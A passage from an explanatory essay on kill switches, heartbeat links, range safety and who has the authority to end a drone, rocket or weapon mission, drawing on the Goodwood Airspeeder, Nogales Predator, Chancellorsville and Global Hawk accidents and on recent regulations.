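The evidence is unclear about which of these happened. After the crash, investigators found that the relay and one power lead had come off the circuit board. The loss of either would have disabled the switch, but the impact could have torn them off, and the switch worked every time once investigators reattached them. The AAIB's follow-up, *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document*, attributes the switch's failure "probably" to a loss of signal. If that is right, the rewiring alone would not have saved the flight.

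The laptop could send commands to the aircraft by radio, but the aircraft could not send back confirmation that it was still receiving. The crew could therefore discover a lost connection only by trying to use it in an emergency.

The switch was also poorly built. Its builders had used a prototyping board with loose jumper wires, and a break in any one wire would have disabled the switch. An electronics specialist found burnt insulation and misaligned parts, and the assemblies failed all three classes of an industry standard, including the one for non-critical items. Nobody had tested the assemblies for vibration, although they flew a few feet from four 32-inch propellers.

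The kill switch and the flight controller were also in the same box. The day before, that box had been in Alauda's other Airspeeder when a faulty battery connection cut the power and caused a hard landing. The crew then moved it to the second aircraft without inspecting it in detail. Two unrelated failures within 65 seconds would be unlikely, so both may have had the same cause, such as damage from that landing. But the switch may have stopped working earlier in the flight, or may never have had a signal on that part of the airfield. The AAIB found no proof either way.

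In its first written report to the regulator, 48 days after the crash, Alauda instead said that the crew had deliberately not used the kill switch because the aircraft was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed that this was incorrect, and the company could not establish where the account had come from.

### What the preflight test tested

Before takeoff, the crew had successfully used the kill switch to isolate the aircraft while they handled it on the ground. This tested the laptop, relay and wiring, but only at close range, with the motors stopped and no vibration.

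The day before, they had also checked the radio signal around the airfield. They took the control box out of the aircraft and carried it to the edges of the flying area, with its antennas facing away from the transmitter, and the signal never fell below four of five bars. But they checked only the pilot's link, not the kill switch's frequency, and they did it without the aluminum frame that would surround the box in flight and might block the signal.

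The transmitter was also running at a hundredth of the power Alauda had used in Australia, on a frequency that British rules don't allow for airborne use. The July 3 flight and the accident flight were its first two at that power. A short hover after takeoff to check the controls might have exposed a problem, but the pilot skipped it.

Even a perfect kill switch would have left the crew very little time. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, had limited the aircraft to 11 meters per second and a height of 20 meters. If the switch cut power at those limits, the aircraft would fall for two seconds and travel 22 meters horizontally, ignoring air resistance. The safety buffer was 45 meters wide, which left 23 meters, or 2.1 seconds, to act. European guidance from later that year uses a reaction time of two seconds. At Goodwood, the pilot had to notice the problem and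 tell his colleague, who then had to type a command.

In fact the aircraft reached 25 meters per second during the display. At that speed it would have traveled about 50 meters while falling, enough to cross the buffer, even if the power had gone off instantly. If it had been flying toward the guests' terrace, 75 meters from the edge of the display area, and the crew had taken one second to react, it would have reached the terrace.

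### A switch that needs a steady signal

The usual remedy is a **heartbeat**, a short message that the ground transmitter sends many times a second. The motors may run only while these messages keep arriving, so they stop if the transmitter breaks, the radio signal fades or the receiver loses power. Railways use the same rule to brake a train that loses its signal, but stopping a quadcopter's motors makes it fall.

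The designer has to choose how many consecutive missing messages will cut the power. Suppose the transmitter sends ten messages a second and a tenth of them go missing at random. Over an eight-minute flight it sends 4,800 messages, and the expected number of runs of at least k missing messages is about 4,800 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ.

| Messages missed before the power is cut | Delay (seconds) | Needless shutdowns | Extra travel at 11 m/s (meters) |
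|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | About 4 per flight | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 in 23 flights | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 2.3 million flights | 11 |

Radio messages rarely go missing at random. A turn can point the antenna the wrong way, or a building can block the signal, and every message is then lost until the aircraft moves on. With a one-second delay, the aircraft still lands inside the 45-meter buffer, but needless shutdowns are as rare as the table shows only if losses are random. If one flight in 20 has a two-second gap of this kind, one flight in 20 ends in a needless crash. Waiting slightly longer than two seconds would prevent these crashes, and at the legal speed the aircraft would only just land inside the buffer.

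Stopping the motors whenever the kill switch fails prevents fly-aways but causes more crashes. Suppose that in 5,000 flights, the pilot's link fails permanently on 50 and the kill switch fails unnoticed on 100, independently of each other. On average, both fail on one flight. With a switch like the Airspeeder's, the crew bring the aircraft down in the safety area 49 times, and one aircraft flies away. If the motors also stop whenever the switch fails, no aircraft flies away, but 149 crash in the safety area, 100 more than before. To justify this design, a fly-away would have to be at least 100 times as bad as a crash on empty grass. It probably is beside a crowd of 35,000 and under a holding pattern for airliners, but probably isn't for a small drone over a desert range.

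In a cheaper design, the kill switch reports its own condition, so the pilot knows to land if it fails while the pilot's link still works. The flight controller also stops the motors by itself if the pilot's link has been dead for a second or two. In the example, this design results in no fly-aways and 50 crashes in the safety area, almost the same number of crashes as the original design. The crew give up the chance to recover a link that would have come back later.

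This calculation works for an aircraft over an empty field, but a delivery drone above a street should not drop because its heartbeat signal is lost for two seconds. Losing the heartbeat should make the drone land or fly home, and termination should be reserved for a drone that is leaving its permitted area.

Stop controls can also be too easy to trigger. The US Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, had a self-destruct sequence that an operator could start by tapping the space bar, according to a Pentagon test report that HeliHub (2011) summarizes. Requiring two separate actions would prevent most accidental activations and delay a deliberate one by perhaps a second.

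### Nogales: cutting the link on purpose

The lost-link response can be the wrong choice. At about 3:50 a.m. on April 25, 2006, a Predator B patrolling for US Customs and Border Protection crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The Predator B has a wingspan of 66 feet and a maximum weight of 10,000 pounds.

Its control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the other. FlightGlobal reports that such freezes had happened 16 times in the previous four months. A lever on the second console was in its middle position, which locked the camera's iris when the console was used for the camera. Once the console took over the flying, that position shut off the engine's fuel. The pilot was supposed to follow a checklist that included matching the levers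 before the transfer, but he was in a hurry and did not use it.

He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but not why. The console used the same warning tone for every kind of fault, and the technician who heard it thought it meant a lost satellite connection. They concluded that the second console had frozen too, so the technician switched off the ground transmitter to make the aircraft begin its lost-link routine (NTSB, *Brief of Accident*, 2007).

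The routine was to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a preset course until somebody restored contact. The aircraft turned onto the course but could not climb without an engine. To save battery power, it had shut down some equipment, including the satellite link that served as backup control and the transponder that showed air traffic controllers its position. Without the satellite equipment, the automatic ignition could not restart the engine. The aircraft sank below the ground antennas' line of sight, and the crew never regained contact.

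The second console was working throughout, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. An instructor came in shortly after the technician cut the link and saw that the levers were in the wrong position, but moving them had no effect because commands could no longer reach the aircraft. Customs had approved this pilot to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor had been in a hangar across the ramp.

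The Predator crashed at Nogales because a lever in the wrong position cut off its fuel. It had no means of continuing its patrol, so the crash was not a mission-persistence failure. But its lost-link routine did have a persistence problem. Even with a working engine, the aircraft could not land by itself, so if the link never came back, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. A contractor had picked the route using satellite pictures from a website, some of them one to three years old, and nobody had used another method to check that it avoided populated areas.

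In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB asked Customs for a lost-link route that ends in a safe place to crash, a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link, and enough battery power to run every system essential to control. It also asked that the transponder keep working after an engine failure. The manufacturer proposed blocking any transfer of control while the lever positions don't match, which would have prevented this accident at the first step.

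### The Fire Scout heads for Washington

On August 2, 2010, a Fire Scout lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from a naval base in Maryland. It flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington when it should have returned to base (FlightGlobal, 2010). A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the city and that the operators regained control after about 20 minutes. IEEE Spectrum, citing The New York Times, reports about 30 minutes.

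The Navy blamed a software anomaly and developed a fix. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gives the most specific explanation, though it is second-hand. A command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to begin its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. This account describes a familiar kind of bug called a **race condition**, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

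Such bugs are hard to find by ordinary testing. Suppose the software is vulnerable for a tenth of a second as the routine begins, and commands arrive at random about once every ten seconds. Then one lost link in 100 would trigger the failure. A tester who cut the link 20 times would have an 18 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 300 trials for a 95 percent chance. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours without a similar incident. A better test sends commands at the moment the routine begins.

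This case meets the three conditions. The software had a fault, the helicopter flew on when it should have turned back, and that took it into restricted airspace. It ended well because the operators switched to a second control station. At Nogales, a second station was also running, but the aircraft had already descended out of its reach. Alauda had promised in its documents to have a spare transmitter for the Airspeeder, but the transmitter was in the workshop during the flight.

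### Rules for a stop order

Every command should expire after a set time, and the designer should decide what replaces it. The Airspeeder's motors were set to stop if they received no commands, but the flight controller kept sending them the pilot's last throttle setting as if it were new. The time limit should run from the pilot's last message, not from the controller's latest copy of it.

Expiry doesn't protect against a new command sent by mistake. The towed US Navy drone boat capsized its support boat after someone accidentally sent it a start command. A latching cut-off guards against this because once someone switches the engine off, no radio command can start it until a person resets the switch on board. A heartbeat switch must also latch, or a returning signal could restart the propellers while someone is picking up the drone.

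**A kill switch's link should report whether it is working.** A two-way connection would have warned the Airspeeder's crew if the switch failed before the pilot's link did, and they could have landed. If both failed together, the warning would have come too late, so an automatic response is still needed.

**A kill switch needs its own power, and so does everything it relies on.** The Airspeeder's kill switch had a separate battery, which is good practice but did not help with a lost signal or a loose wire. At Nogales, the aircraft's power-saving scheme switched off the backup link when the crew most needed it.

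**Kill-switch tests should cover the whole path from the command to the motors, under flight conditions.** For the Airspeeder, this would have meant putting the control box in its frame, tying the aircraft down at the far edge of the display area, running the motors, sending the kill command from the laptop and checking that the motors stopped. No other test described in the AAIB's report would have checked the range, the frame's effect on the signal and the vibration together.

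### What the regulators changed

The AAIB made 15 recommendations: one to Alauda, 13 to the CAA and one to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Alauda retired the Mk II and said it now analyzes how each part of its aircraft could fail and what effect that would have. The CAA had approved the Goodwood flights without meeting Alauda or inspecting the aircraft. It agreed to examine larger custom-built drones and watch a test flight before authorizing them, but would not commit to doing so every time.

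The CAA made its clearest statement on kill switches in December 2021, when it told the AAIB that it was unlikely to accept a safety device that needs a radio signal to trigger it. An acceptable device would have to fail safe or trigger itself when the link is lost. This requirement would rule out the Airspeeder's switch, and it amounts to the rule that commands should expire. The statement described how the CAA's staff would judge applications, but it was not a regulation.

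The formal requirements are weaker. The AAIB wanted operators whose safety systems rely on a radio link to submit radio surveys for the CAA to review. The CAA replied that the law doesn't require this and issued guidance on keeping records instead, a response the AAIB rated "Not Adequate". The AAIB also asked for a minimum standard for safety systems. The CAA did not set one, but published examples, asked operators to consider them and pointed to a new risk assessment method that was still in development. The AAIB accepted that this met the intent of its recommendation. That seems generous, because an operator can consider a safety system and still leave it out.

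In its guidance, the CAA now asks operators to describe their control link and what they plan to do if they lose it. That would have made Alauda write down what its aircraft did without a signal, but Alauda had already described this misleadingly in earlier documents, which the CAA had approved. In 2021, the CAA noted that automatic return-to-home modes were not yet subject to certification, and that a standard for drone parachutes existed but was optional.

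European standards have advanced further, but mostly for other aircraft. EASA helped to develop a set for drones that can deliver more than 80 joules, the last of which appeared in July 2024. These standards apply to the "open" category of low-risk flights with drones under 25 kilograms. According to EASA, the Goodwood flight would fall in the "specific" category, where the operator proposes safeguards and the national regulator judges whether they are adequate.

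## Who has the authority to end a mission

At Goodwood, the Airspeeder's crew knew they had to end the flight, but their kill switch did not work. Off Point Mugu, California, on November 16, 2013, several people could have stopped a drone from hitting a warship, but none did in time. The drone flew into the port side of the cruiser USS Chancellorsville, leaving a 3-foot hole and slightly injuring two sailors, according to the U.S. Navy's *Chancellorsville Sailors Awarded Medals for Heroism and Bravery Following 2013 Drone Strike* (2015). Repairs took about six months and cost some $30 million.

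The drone was a BQM-74E, a 13-foot jet-powered target shaped like a missile. The cruiser was there to test new software for Aegis, the Navy's system for tracking and shooting down missiles, and that day's exercise was only to track the drone (Navy Times, 2015). A control team at the Point Mugu naval base launched it straight at the ship and was supposed to turn it away before it arrived.

### Seventeen seconds late

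Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a blog post fiercely critical of the Navy, quotes the investigators' memos, as do several reader comments below it. The memos attribute the trouble to a misconfigured control system, which flooded its network with messages and became unstable. The system had malfunctioned several times that day. According to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, the control team knew this but launched the drone anyway and did not tell the ship's crew.

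When the team ordered the drone to turn, it kept going. On the ship, the close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun for last-moment defense, produced a "recommend fire" alert. The gun's operator called out the alert to the room, but nobody with the authority to fire gave the order. The drone hit the ship at 13:14:00, 17 seconds before the test conductor called "Rogue Drone".

Such a drone covers a nautical mile in about seven seconds at its top speed of 515 knots. The test conductor would have had to make the call 31 seconds earlier to make it while the drone was still two nautical miles away.

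| Who | What they knew | What they could have done | Likely reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control team | The control system had been failing all day | Cancel the launch, warn the ship or call the drone rogue sooner | They thought a hit was extremely unlikely |
| Gun operator | The gun system recommended firing | Pass on the alert | Three senior officers held the authority to fire |
| Air warfare coordinator | The operator had called out the alert | Authorize firing | The exercise script had no such step |
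| Tactical action officer and captain | The drone was flying at the ship, as planned | Authorize firing | The operator had not sent the alert over the internal network, and they expected the drone to turn |

Accounts differ on whose job it was to declare the drone rogue. NBC San Diego faults people on the ship for not doing so. A reader on Navy Matters, quoting the report, says the ship's combat center was waiting for Point Mugu to do it. If both are right, each side was relying on the other. Associated Press' *Navy* (2014) adds that the report found the control tower at Point Mugu slow to react.

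The crew also had a reason to distrust their screens. On earlier runs, the screens had often shown a drone still approaching after it had turned away. A retired systems engineer, who had not worked on Aegis, gives a probable cause in the comments on Navy Matters. When a tracking system loses contact with a target, it displays the target where its last known course and speed would have taken it. Engineers call this **coasting**, and it amounts to the prediction step of a navigation filter with no measurement to correct it. A tracker tuned for incoming missiles is likely to lose a target that suddenly reverses, because missiles don't do that. So the crew had learned to expect a false inbound track at the point in a run when a real one would be most dangerous.

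The blog suggests displaying a lost target as a growing circle that covers everywhere it could have gone. After five seconds at top speed, the circle would be 0.7 nautical miles in radius. The engineer objects to a special tracking mode for drones because it would train crews on something other than the system they fight with. That is a good objection to changing the tracker, but the circle would change only how a lost target is displayed, and crews could use the same display in combat. On November 16 the drone never turned, so the radar probably never lost it, and if lost targets had been shown as circles, a solid track would have meant a real drone.

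Firing was also risky, partly because there was a destroyer on the range. Another reader quotes the report as describing a widespread belief in the fleet that shooting at a BQM-74 within two nautical miles would cause serious shrapnel damage to the firing ship. Published estimates put the gun's effective range at around one mile, so a crew member who believed this would hardly ever have thought it safe to fire.

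Under the rule for stopping under suspicion, p > S/H, firing is still the better choice. If a needless shot costs $1 million for the drone and $4 million for the risk of damage from shrapnel and stray rounds, and a collision costs $30 million in repairs, firing is cheaper on average once the chance of a collision exceeds 17 percent. The chance is probably well above that for a drone that has missed its turn and is still closing, and this calculation omits the danger to the crew.

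The strike meets all three conditions for a mission-persistence failure because the control system was faulty, the drone kept to its course, and a turn would have prevented the collision. Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, wrote that nearly everyone involved had thought a hit extremely unlikely, and that this "false confidence" made them slower to recognize the problem and act on it.

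### An officer outside the mission

Rocket ranges faced this problem in the 1940s. In May 1947, a modified V-2 launched from White Sands, New Mexico, flew south instead of north and crashed outside Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. Nobody was hurt. American ranges later developed **range safety**, an institution for stopping runaway rockets.

The **range safety officer** has a central role in ending a mission and works for the range, not for the team whose vehicle is flying. The team wants its data or its satellite in orbit, but the officer's job is to protect people and property, and a lost rocket doesn't count as the officer's failure.

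The range also writes **destruct criteria** before the launch, when nobody yet has to watch an expensive rocket drift off course. Many of these rules concern the **instantaneous impact point**, the place where the vehicle would land if its engines stopped now. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, that point lies ahead of the vehicle by

d = vₓ × (vᵧ + √(vᵧ² + 2gh)) / g

where vₓ is the horizontal speed, vᵧ the upward speed, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket 20 kilometers up, climbing at 800 meters per second and moving sideways at 500, would stay in the air for another 185 seconds and land about 93 kilometers away.

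The impact point can move much faster than the rocket. If the engines push this rocket toward a town at 20 meters per second squared, each second of thrust shifts the impact point by 20 × 185 meters, or 3.7 kilometers. An officer who needs three seconds to react must have a limit line at least 11 kilometers short of the town. A computer that reacts in a tenth of a second needs less than 400 meters. Both distances must be increased to allow for scattered debris.

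Finally, the officer has a command path separate from the vehicle's ordinary controls. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes one that NASA built for unmanned aircraft in California. The officer presses a button on a dedicated panel. Ground equipment encodes, encrypts and transmits the command, and a monitor picks up the signal to confirm that the right command was sent. The aircraft carries two receivers with separate power supplies. Onboard logic checks both and ends the flight by itself only if both fail. If each receiver failed on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other, this rule would cause one needless termination in a million flights, compared with about one in 500 if either failure were enough.

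The exercise at Point Mugu lacked, above all, a written criterion for declaring the drone rogue. According to a finding quoted on Navy Matters, its script had no procedure for checking whether the drone was still inbound after the planned turn. A rule such as "if it has not turned by four nautical miles, call it rogue" would have given the ship up to 28 seconds to respond. One reader argues that a range safety officer needs to be present for any run aimed straight at a ship. The reader adds that the Navy's supersonic targets fly preset paths under strict termination rules, whereas a controller could fly the BQM-74 by hand.

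### From an officer to a computer

Rockets increasingly carry an **autonomous flight safety system**, which can end a flight without a human command. Its onboard computers use their own position data to compare the flight with limits chosen by people and loaded before launch. If the rocket breaks a limit, the computers cut its thrust or fire explosive charges. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first relied on such a system as its main protection in February 2017.

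One advantage of an onboard system became clear that May, when safety officials in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after four minutes because they had stopped receiving its data. The rocket was healthy, but a contractor had set up the ground equipment incorrectly. The officials followed a sensible rule, since a rocket that nobody can track might be heading anywhere. An onboard system, which Rocket Lab switched to in December 2019, would not have needed the ground equipment.

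Ending a mission quickly requires equipment strong enough to carry out the decision. In April 2023, SpaceX's first full-size Starship lost control and its automatic system fired explosive charges, but the rocket held together for roughly another 40 seconds.

### A valid order from the wrong range

On March 29, 1999, a Global Hawk, a $45 million reconnaissance drone, was flying normally at 41,000 feet over the California desert. About 20 minutes after takeoff from Edwards Air Force Base, it shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. This surprised the pilot of the F-16 flying alongside, Thompson reports in *The Pentagon Capers*. The drone crashed inside restricted airspace, and nobody was hurt.

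The drone had executed a termination command from another team's transmitter. That team, more than 250 kilometers away at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, was testing the transmitter to prepare for Global Hawk flights the following month. The drone could not distinguish the test signal from a command meant for it.

According to Norris in Flight International, the drone constantly received a monitor tone and would fly home if that tone stopped. A second tone armed the termination system, and a third, protective tone kept the armed system from acting. In this account, the drone banked in a turn and briefly lost the protective tone just as the command arrived. Flight International (2000) later reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating at the time, so it is unclear what protective tone the drone could have lost. The Air Force found that the drone flew so high that it lost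 the Edwards signal and picked up the next strongest (Associated Press, 1999). All three accounts agree that the command was a test signal meant for another aircraft, and the Air Force's investigation traced it to Nellis.

The teams had broken no rule about frequencies, because ranges had to coordinate frequencies only within one training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. That rule suited low-flying aircraft, but at 41,000 feet the drone could receive signals from about 460 kilometers away. The distance to the radio horizon, in kilometers, is roughly 4.1 times the square root of an aircraft's height in meters.

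The Global Hawk crash was the reverse of a mission-persistence failure, because a working aircraft ended its mission when it should have continued. Every part of the termination chain worked, but nothing checked who had given the order. A termination system therefore needs **authentication**, a way to confirm that a command comes from someone authorized to give it. Tow lists the crash among the events that led NASA and the military to develop encrypted termination commands. The common older system used three tones in a simple sequence, much like a signal on FM radio.

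Encryption solves this problem only if each mission has its own key or address. The team at Nellis was preparing to fly the same type of drone. If the two teams had shared a key, the drone would have accepted an encrypted order too.

It also does not protect against a mistake by an authorized sender. In November 2001, a missile called STARS was flying normally from Kodiak, Alaska, when a mistaken destruct action ended its flight after about 55 seconds. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) records that the crew were transferring control of the termination receiver from a ground transmitter to one on an aircraft at the time. Tow counts this loss as another reason for the new system. But if the mistaken command came from the missile's own transmitters, it would have carried the correct key. A handover needs its own safeguard, such as keeping the system unable to fire until the new transmitter has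 confirmed control.

By 2011, the encrypted system had worked without failure in about 80 operations, half of them flights. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about 4 percent.

### People or programs?

Speed is the best argument for automatic termination, but it applies only when danger develops faster than people can respond. It applies to the rocket near the town and to the drone's last miles toward the Chancellorsville, when an operator had to alert an officer by voice. But before that, the control team had most of a day to conclude that its equipment was unfit, and a faster computer on the ship would not have helped them decide. DART's trouble also built up over hours, so it didn't need split-second timing, but it had no command link.

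The argument for human authority is that people can use information nobody thought to program, but that information can also mislead them. On the Chancellorsville, experience with coasting tracks made a real threat look harmless. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made the opposite mistake in the Red Sea and fired two missiles at two American fighter jets, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They hit one jet, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people on the cruiser had identified the jet they hit as an anti-ship missile of the kind Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing.

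Investigators called that shootdown entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, so better-prepared people might have judged correctly. But the two cases suggest that human judgment is least reliable in the final seconds, when people only have time to match what they see on the screen with what they expected. Their judgment is more useful before launch, when they can ask why the control system keeps failing.

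The people who set an automatic system's limits still feel pressure to finish the mission. A launch company that wants fewer aborted flights could widen the permitted corridor by five kilometers, and the onboard computer would apply the wider limit. So even when the decision is made on board, an outsider like the range safety officer still has to approve the limits in advance, instead of watching the flight.

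False triggers are a risk with both arrangements. The Global Hawk, STARS and Electron losses all involved a command from the ground, and a system that decides on board and accepts no radio commands would have avoided all three. However, every vehicle in a fleet may run the same on-board software and so contain the same mistake. A false trigger does less harm on a rocket over the ocean than on a delivery drone over a street, so automatic destruction is much easier to justify for rockets.

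Accountability does not necessarily depend on who pressed the button. After the Chancellorsville strike, Harris took administrative action against the captain and three other officers, and wrote that he doubted the control team could keep serving the fleet's ships. The captain had the authority and the means to fire, and Navy regulations made the safety of the ship his first duty, though penalizing him may seem harsh because the control team had kept the faults from him. After the Global Hawk crash, an Air Force spokesman said that nobody was to blame, even though people had pressed the buttons at Nellis.

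Having a person decide when to end a mission doesn't guarantee that anyone is accountable for the decision. An automatic system can have clear accountability if one named person approves its limits and another confirms before launch that it works. For the Global Hawk, this would have made someone responsible for checking which other transmitters' signals the drone could receive.

At Point Mugu, a different default might have helped more than a quicker officer or an automatic gun. The drone would turn away only if it received a command to do so. If it had needed a new command to continue past a certain distance, a failed control link would have made it turn by itself. That default would not have helped if the drone's rudder had jammed or its position reading had been wrong, so the ship would still have needed permission and a plan to shoot.

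### What the rules say now

The FAA's Part 450 launch rules make the company launching a rocket responsible for protecting the public. As issued in 2020, they limit the expected number of public casualties to 0.0001 per launch. They also require the company to calculate the expected number of casualties from each foreseeable failure, assuming it happens, however unlikely it is. If that number is above 0.001, the company must be able to abort the flight or show that the vehicle has a sufficient record of reliability. If it is above 0.01, an abort system must be 99.9 percent reliable, with 95 percent confidence.

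This conditional test is a good answer to the false confidence that Harris described, because a team can't avoid planning for a hit by arguing that one is extremely remote. The reliability figure is harder to verify. Proving it by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so the rules also rely on design standards and analysis. The rules don't specify whether an officer or a computer should end the mission, and they allow a person to be part of the abort system.

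The main policy for American weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get new instructions from its operator. This abort rule is fairly strong, but it depends on the weapon detecting that it has gone outside those limits.

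A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appeared to be public by early December. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable and requires autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would protect them if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

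Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It cites the speed of future warfare as a reason the military may need completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

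The change would reverse the effect of hesitation. On the Chancellorsville, the gun system recommended firing but needed an officer's approval, so the gun did not fire when the officer did nothing. If the system acts first and a person can only stop it, the same hesitation lets the attack go ahead. The person monitoring it would need enough time to intervene, which is hard to reconcile with a design chosen for speed.

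The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on July 1 and is non-mandatory. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from shore (PortCalls, *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*). The crew who manage the ship, on board or remotely, should be able to understand what the system is doing and override it (Shipping Telegraph, *IMO adopts first-ever global code for autonomous ships*, 2026).

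Naming one master avoids the confusion at Point Mugu, where people on the ship and people on shore could each wait for the other to act. But a master on shore can override a ship only while the link works. If the link fails, the master remains responsible for a vessel that nobody can command, and the ship has to rely on its own abort rules. The code doesn't apply to naval drone boats like the one that ran over another off California in 2025. It is also voluntary, so a cargo ship has to follow it only if the country whose flag it flies requires it.
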